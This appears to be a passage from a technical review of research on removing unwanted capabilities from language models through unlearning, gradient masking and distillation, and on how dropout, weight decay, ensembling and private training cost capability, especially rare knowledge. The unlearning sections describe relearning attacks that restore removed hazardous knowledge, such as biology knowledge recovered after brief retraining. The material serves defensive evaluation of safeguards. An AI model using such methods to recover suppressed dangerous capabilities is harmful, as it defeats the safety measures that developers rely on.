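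Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With complete labels, removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. They also trained an 800-million-parameter model with labels on only half of the data. After removal, its loss on the sensitive subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering gave a loss matching the 85% point. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general knowledge of language, which methods of this kind aren't meant to remove. They have not tested whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

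### Unlearning, damage and distillation

Developers can train a model to stop showing an unwanted capability, but a little further training often brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's outputs are a poor guide to how easily this happens. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages almost matched the English-only model's. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

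Their method, UNDO, uses this difference in three steps. The first suppresses the capability by ordinary unlearning, for example by making the model's predictions on Korean text as uncertain as possible. The second damages the weights $\theta$ of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise. In the third step, the damaged model learns to copy the outputs of the undamaged one, which no longer display the capability. A larger $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning, but also meant more training to repair it.

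Only the first step depends on labels, which covered less than 0.01% of the training data. The damage applies to every weight equally, and the network relearns English because the teacher model's outputs still contain it. Unlike ordinary regularisation, the method therefore doesn't depend on the unwanted capability being more fragile than the others.

Noise also matters less than the method's name suggests. The amount of shrinkage and mixing, $\alpha$, affected robustness much more than the noise scale $\beta$. In the most realistic test, on hazardous knowledge in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, so the damage consisted only of multiplying every weight by 0.75. This still slowed relearning, although the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Shrinking all weights together leaves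 their ratios unchanged, so it is hard to see how that step alone could erase a particular feature, and the retraining that follows must cause much of the effect.

Uncertainty in the weights can also protect the unlearning itself. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that one standard method leaves a model at a sharp low point of the loss, where small changes to the weights can undo the unlearning. One remedy is to train the model to stay unlearned under the most harmful small change to its weights. Lee and colleagues tested a method of this type and found that it helped against weak attempts at relearning but much less against strong ones.

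### Removed, weakened or moved?

Low performance on a concept is compatible with all three outcomes, so researchers need further tests. In the most common one, they retrain the model on the unwanted material and measure how quickly the ability returns. The result means little without a comparison, because any capable model can learn a new subject. Shilov and colleagues compared several ways of removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters, and measured how much retraining each resulting model needed to match one that had learned biology normally.

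| Method | Retraining steps | Biology text used (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts internal representations after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Gradient masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge easy to recover. Gradient masking looks as thorough as strict filtering, but the masked model was also slightly worse on general text, which could slow its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally weak on general text, its later progress matched that of a model with only the biology articles filtered out. They also found that the loss had risen broadly across tokens, not just on a few words.

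A stricter version of the test distinguishes recovered knowledge from new learning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers make a model unlearn a set of material, retrain it on one part and test it on the other. If the two parts contain unrelated facts, retraining on the first can't teach the second, so any improvement on the second must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger used a test of this kind in 2024 and found that leading unlearning methods allowed more than 88% of the knowledge to return.

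Probing instead tests what information the network's hidden layers contain. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of a hidden layer and 5 to 9 to the other, with an L1 penalty on the activations to make the halves specialise. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw the digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for all the others. This is good evidence that the second half held little usable information about 0 to 4. However, a more powerful decoder might recover more, and a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information recovered.

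Retraining has a similar limitation as a test of removal, because it measures how easily gradient descent can restore an ability. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method for making that restoration harder. The method briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on unwanted material to find the neurons that become more active. In the real model, it pushes those neurons' inputs so far below zero that their gradients almost vanish. That should slow relearning whether or not the knowledge is gone, so slow relearning in such a model would be weak evidence of removal.

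## What does it cost in capability?

Whether uncertainty-aware training makes a model less capable depends mainly on how much the model would otherwise overfit. A language model trained on each text only once usually gets worse with ordinary dropout. One trained many times on a small collection of text can get much better with dropout, strong weight decay or ensembling. Even when average performance improves, the model may lose rare knowledge. Some of the methods also need far more computing power.

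A method can therefore leave a model without concepts that the task needs or without rare knowledge, or it can require more compute. Most of the experiments measure only how well a model predicts, so "concept" here means any learned pattern that improves predictions.

### Why the same penalty can help or harm

Suppose a concept should have a strength of 1, and a network estimates that strength from $n$ examples with an error variance of $100/n$. If regularisation multiplies the estimate by $c$, the expected squared error is

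$$(1-c)^2 + c^2\,\frac{100}{n}$$

The first term is the harm from weakening a real effect. The second is the error that remains because the network has fitted chance patterns in its data.

| Examples | Error with no shrinkage | Error when $c=0.5$ | Best $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Shrinking the concept by half halves the error with 100 examples, but makes the error 25 times larger with 10,000. Training on the same 100 examples 100 times isn't equivalent to having 10,000 different ones, because repetition adds no new information and gives the network more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the data. The calculation is consistent with the bicycle-sharing test, where data were plentiful and the best dropout rate was zero.

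### One pass over the data

Until recently, developers trained most large language models on each text about once, so the models had little chance to overfit. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers gradually abandoned dropout as models grew. GPT-3 still used it, while Google's PaLM used it only for fine-tuning. The paper also cites evidence that ordinary dropout lowers performance in single-pass training.

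Dropout may also make a model's knowledge harder to change. A gradient-based method for editing facts worked better on language models pretrained without dropout, while a method that edits internal representations worked equally well with or without it. This is possibly because dropout encourages a network to store several copies of a fact, so an edit has to change all of them.

Elhoushi and colleagues argue that layer dropout, a different kind of dropout, is still worth using. It skips whole layers at random for each training sequence, which saves the compute those layers would have used. They trained models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters, mostly on 20 tokens of text per parameter. The table compares four ways to save 20% of the training compute for a 906-million-parameter model.

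| Where layers are dropped | When | Increase in loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Equally at all depths | Constant throughout training | 2.8% |
| Mostly in later layers | Constant throughout training | 2.3% |
| Mostly in later layers | Rising from zero | 7.0% |
| Mostly in later layers | Falling to zero | 1.6% |

All four models had the same average amount of dropout, so its timing matters a great deal. This fits the regression that Ren and colleagues used to explain ordinary training, in which noise weakened a necessary concept, which recovered as the noise fell. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest instead that early noise makes the network explore more solutions before it settles on one. Their experiments measured loss rather than concepts, so they don't distinguish between the two explanations.

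In larger models, layer dropout either reduced capability slightly or improved it. With 1.8 billion parameters, it cut compute by 15% and lowered the loss from 1.849 to 1.836. With 3.9 billion, it cut compute by 20% but raised the loss from 1.732 to 1.745. The 8.2-billion-parameter model had no counterpart trained without layer dropout.

Training a smaller ordinary model could also save 20% of the compute, so that is the fair comparison for layer dropout. The larger of the two ordinary models above had about 6% lower loss and used roughly 4.7 times as much compute. On that trend, using 20% less compute would raise the loss by about 0.9%, compared with 0.75% for layer dropout. Layer dropout's advantage is therefore slight at 3.9 billion parameters, although it was clearer at 1.8 billion.

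Layer dropout also made the models much less dependent on any particular layer, and it barely reduced the performance of the complete model. When Elhoushi and colleagues skipped every other layer of the finished 3.9-billion-parameter models, the loss rose to 2.13 with dropout training and 6.45 without it.

### Many passes over limited data

Training on each text only once is becoming less common because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes this shift and notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

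Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each.

Much stronger weight decay reversed this. The best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest models. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes through the data together, larger models were consistently better. Averaging several models improved results further.

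| Method | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 |
| Many models of 300 million parameters, with the best settings for one model | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Many very large models | 3.17 |

A reduction of 0.1 in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. All the figures except the first are extrapolations to unlimited model size or ensemble size, so they are less certain than measured losses. But the improvement was already large in models Kim and colleagues actually trained. They estimate that the usual method would need 3.75 times as much data to match their ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

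The best ensembles used about half as much weight decay and twice as many passes over the training data as the best single models. Each member overfitted more, but averaging weakens the chance patterns that the members don't share. Regularising each member as heavily as a single model can therefore remove cues that would have helped the ensemble.

Dropout can also help when training data is repeated. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens, repeated 120 times. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% with ordinary training, 50.0% with weight decay of 0.5, and 51.3% with a 10% dropout rate in the fully connected layers. A 50% dropout rate was too high. The ordinary model's accuracy began to decline about two thirds of the way through training, so stopping it earlier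 would probably have narrowed the gap.

In a follow-up, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, measured how the best weight decay $\lambda^*$ changes with the number of parameters $N$, the number of passes $R$ and the number of different tokens $U$. They searched for the best settings in 110 combinations, using models of 30 to 398 million parameters, and fitted the relationship

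$$\lambda^* \propto \frac{N^{0.40}\,R^{0.66}}{U^{0.87}}$$

Doubling the model's size raises the best weight decay by about 32%, and doubling the number of passes over the data raises it by 58%. Doubling the amount of text lowers it by 45%. The best penalty is strongest where overfitting is most likely, as the shrinkage calculation predicts. The paper's formula for the loss also has an overfitting term that grows with $R-1$, where $R$ is the number of passes, so the term disappears when a model trains on its data only once.

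With 100 million tokens and fixed weight decay, the lowest achievable loss was 3.35. Adjusting the weight decay and ensembling models reduced it to 3.27 with the same compute, and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Adjusting the weight decay without ensembling also helped, but the loss eventually started to rise again as compute increased.

Stronger weight decay doesn't always help when training data are repeated. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Weight decay didn't help, but an ensemble of eight models raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 35.8% to 40.6%. Weight decay may not have helped because the model had already learned a lot in its earlier training and was less likely to overfit.

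### What an average can hide

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both the original text and copies with random tokens hidden, which works like dropout on the inputs. They combined this with strong weight decay. The combination reduced average loss from 3.347 to 3.317 in models with 1.4 billion parameters, and it helped at every size they tried. However, a model with a lower average loss may still predict some things worse.

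The small average gain combines many large gains and losses. The loss fell by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens and rose by at least 1 on 5.4%. A rise of 1 means the model gives the correct token less than 40% of the probability it had before. Some of these changes would appear between any two separately trained models, so comparing two models trained the same way from different random starts would show how many the method caused.

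The largest gains came mostly where the correct token was common, such as "and" or a comma, but followed unusual text. It would be useful to know what the largest losses had in common, since they could include rare facts.

*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) gives more direct evidence that weight decay affects rare tokens most. In its experiments, stronger weight decay hardly changed the loss on common tokens but greatly increased it on rare ones. The average loss over all tokens barely showed this because rare tokens make up so little of the text.

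Suppose a penalty lowers the loss by 0.05 on the common tokens that make up 99% of a text, and raises it by 1 on the other 1%. The average loss still falls by about 0.04. A developer who chooses the penalty by average loss, as Kim and colleagues did, would prefer the model that does much worse on rare tokens.

The comparison of averages in *The Fair Language Model Paradox* uses training loss, which can rise simply because a model memorises less, so it doesn't prove that very strong weight decay removes rare knowledge. Testing that would require measuring the loss on rare tokens in new text. Still, the result matches the calculation for Liu, Liu and Gore's small network, where an L2 penalty removed the rarest features.

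### Why rare examples may need memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorising a single example can be necessary for accuracy, even if that exact example never appears again. A class such as "bird" contains many smaller groups, such as photos of an unusual species from behind. Most of these groups are rare, and a training set may contain only one example of each.

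When a group appears only once in the training data, a learner can't tell whether it is too rare to matter much or uncommon but likely to appear again. If the other examples don't reveal the right label, the learner has to memorise the labels of both kinds of group or risk losing the useful ones.

Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, where the most common group is twice as common as the second, three times as common as the third, and so on. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only example from their group. On average, each of those groups accounts for only about one in 106,000 future cases, but together they account for 8%. A learner that fails to memorise these examples and instead guesses among ten classes would still be right in a tenth of those cases, so not memorising lowers its accuracy by about 7 percentage points. This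 is a large loss, since the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%.

By the same argument, memorising a lone example is the best policy if its label is more likely to be right than wrong, even though the learner will memorise some errors. The learner doesn't need to memorise mislabelled examples from common groups, because the rest of the group reveals the correct label.

This makes the suppression of memorised examples less attractive than it first seemed, because it removes rare knowledge along with the errors.

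How much capability is lost depends on how much a model can infer about a rare case from the rest of its training. Feldman's calculation assumes it can infer nothing. A model that has already learned a lot about birds might recognise the unusual species without having memorised a photograph of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

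Memorised examples may also help a model outside their own group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle new cases. If so, forgetting those features would reduce capability more than one would estimate by counting rare groups.

### Noisy training and small groups

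Differentially private training shows how strong noise can affect a small group. It is designed to limit how much anyone can learn about a single training example from the finished model. At each step, it shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length (called clipping), then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. It uses noise in a similar way to the five uncertainty-aware methods, though it isn't one of them.

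Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested differentially private training on handwritten digits with a network of 431,000 parameters. They kept only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit.

| Training | Accuracy on the rare digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

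On the digit 2, which was common, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. Longer training did not close the gap.

A batch of 256 images contains about two 8s and 28 of each common digit. Clipping limits each image's gradient to a length of 1, so the 8s can add at most about 2 to the summed gradient, compared with 28 for a common digit. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is small compared with 28 but not with 2. Without clipping, the 8s' gradients can grow to make up for their rarity, which explains why noise alone did much less damage.

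The mean-field networks and dropout have no such clipping, so this experiment doesn't show that they would harm small groups as severely. It does show that a method can make a network much worse at recognising a rare class while barely affecting the common ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in larger networks, including an 11-million-parameter classifier that lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which were rare in its training data. Rarity wasn't the only influence, because in a test with photographs of plants and animals, both the private and the ordinary model recognised reptiles well even though they were relatively rare.

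### The price in compute

The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need, both to train a model and to use it.

| Method | Compute for training | Compute per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | No extra per step | No extra |
| Layer dropout, 3.9 billion parameters | 20% less | No extra |
| Training on masked copies as well | About twice as much per step | No extra |
| Ensemble of eight | Eight times as much | Eight times as much |
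| One model distilled from eight | More than eight times as much | No extra |
| Mean-field network, averaging ten draws | Similar per step | Ten times as much |

Weight decay adds little computation to each training step, but finding the best strength takes many training runs. The formula from Baron and colleagues reduces the compute needed for this search by predicting good settings from smaller models. In one test, it predicted nearly the best settings for a run that used 16 times as much compute as any run used to fit the formula.

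Baron and colleagues also estimated how much compute is needed before averaging two models works better than using all of it to train one. For $U$ tokens of text, the threshold is about $14{,}000\,U^{1.9}$ arithmetic operations. With 100 million tokens, that is roughly enough to train a 398-million-parameter model for 90 passes over the text. Doubling the text raises the threshold almost fourfold, so ensembling is most attractive when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. The estimate comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so it may not hold for the much larger ones that leading developers use.

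Distillation avoids the extra computation an ensemble needs for each prediction. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of eight models with 300 million parameters each, which gave a loss of 3.32. They then trained a single model of that size partly on text the ensemble had generated. The single model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained model of the same size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters.

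However, a student of a single 300-million-parameter model reached about 3.43, so more than half of the gain did not require an ensemble. This is perhaps because generated text gives a model more varied material than repeating the original. Kim and colleagues use Allen-Zhu and Li's theory to offer another explanation, in which the student combines cues from its teacher with others it learns by training from its own random start.

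Some methods need far more compute. Private training of a 27-million-parameter image classifier took about four days instead of eight hours, and weight-sparse transformers need even more compute.

A mean-field network makes a prediction with each of several draws of the weights, then averages the predictions. Using only the mean weights would require just one prediction but lose any benefit of averaging. The mean-field networks that Ren and colleagues and Feng and colleagues studied had at most about 11 million weights, far too few to show how much rare knowledge a variational language model with billions of parameters would lose.
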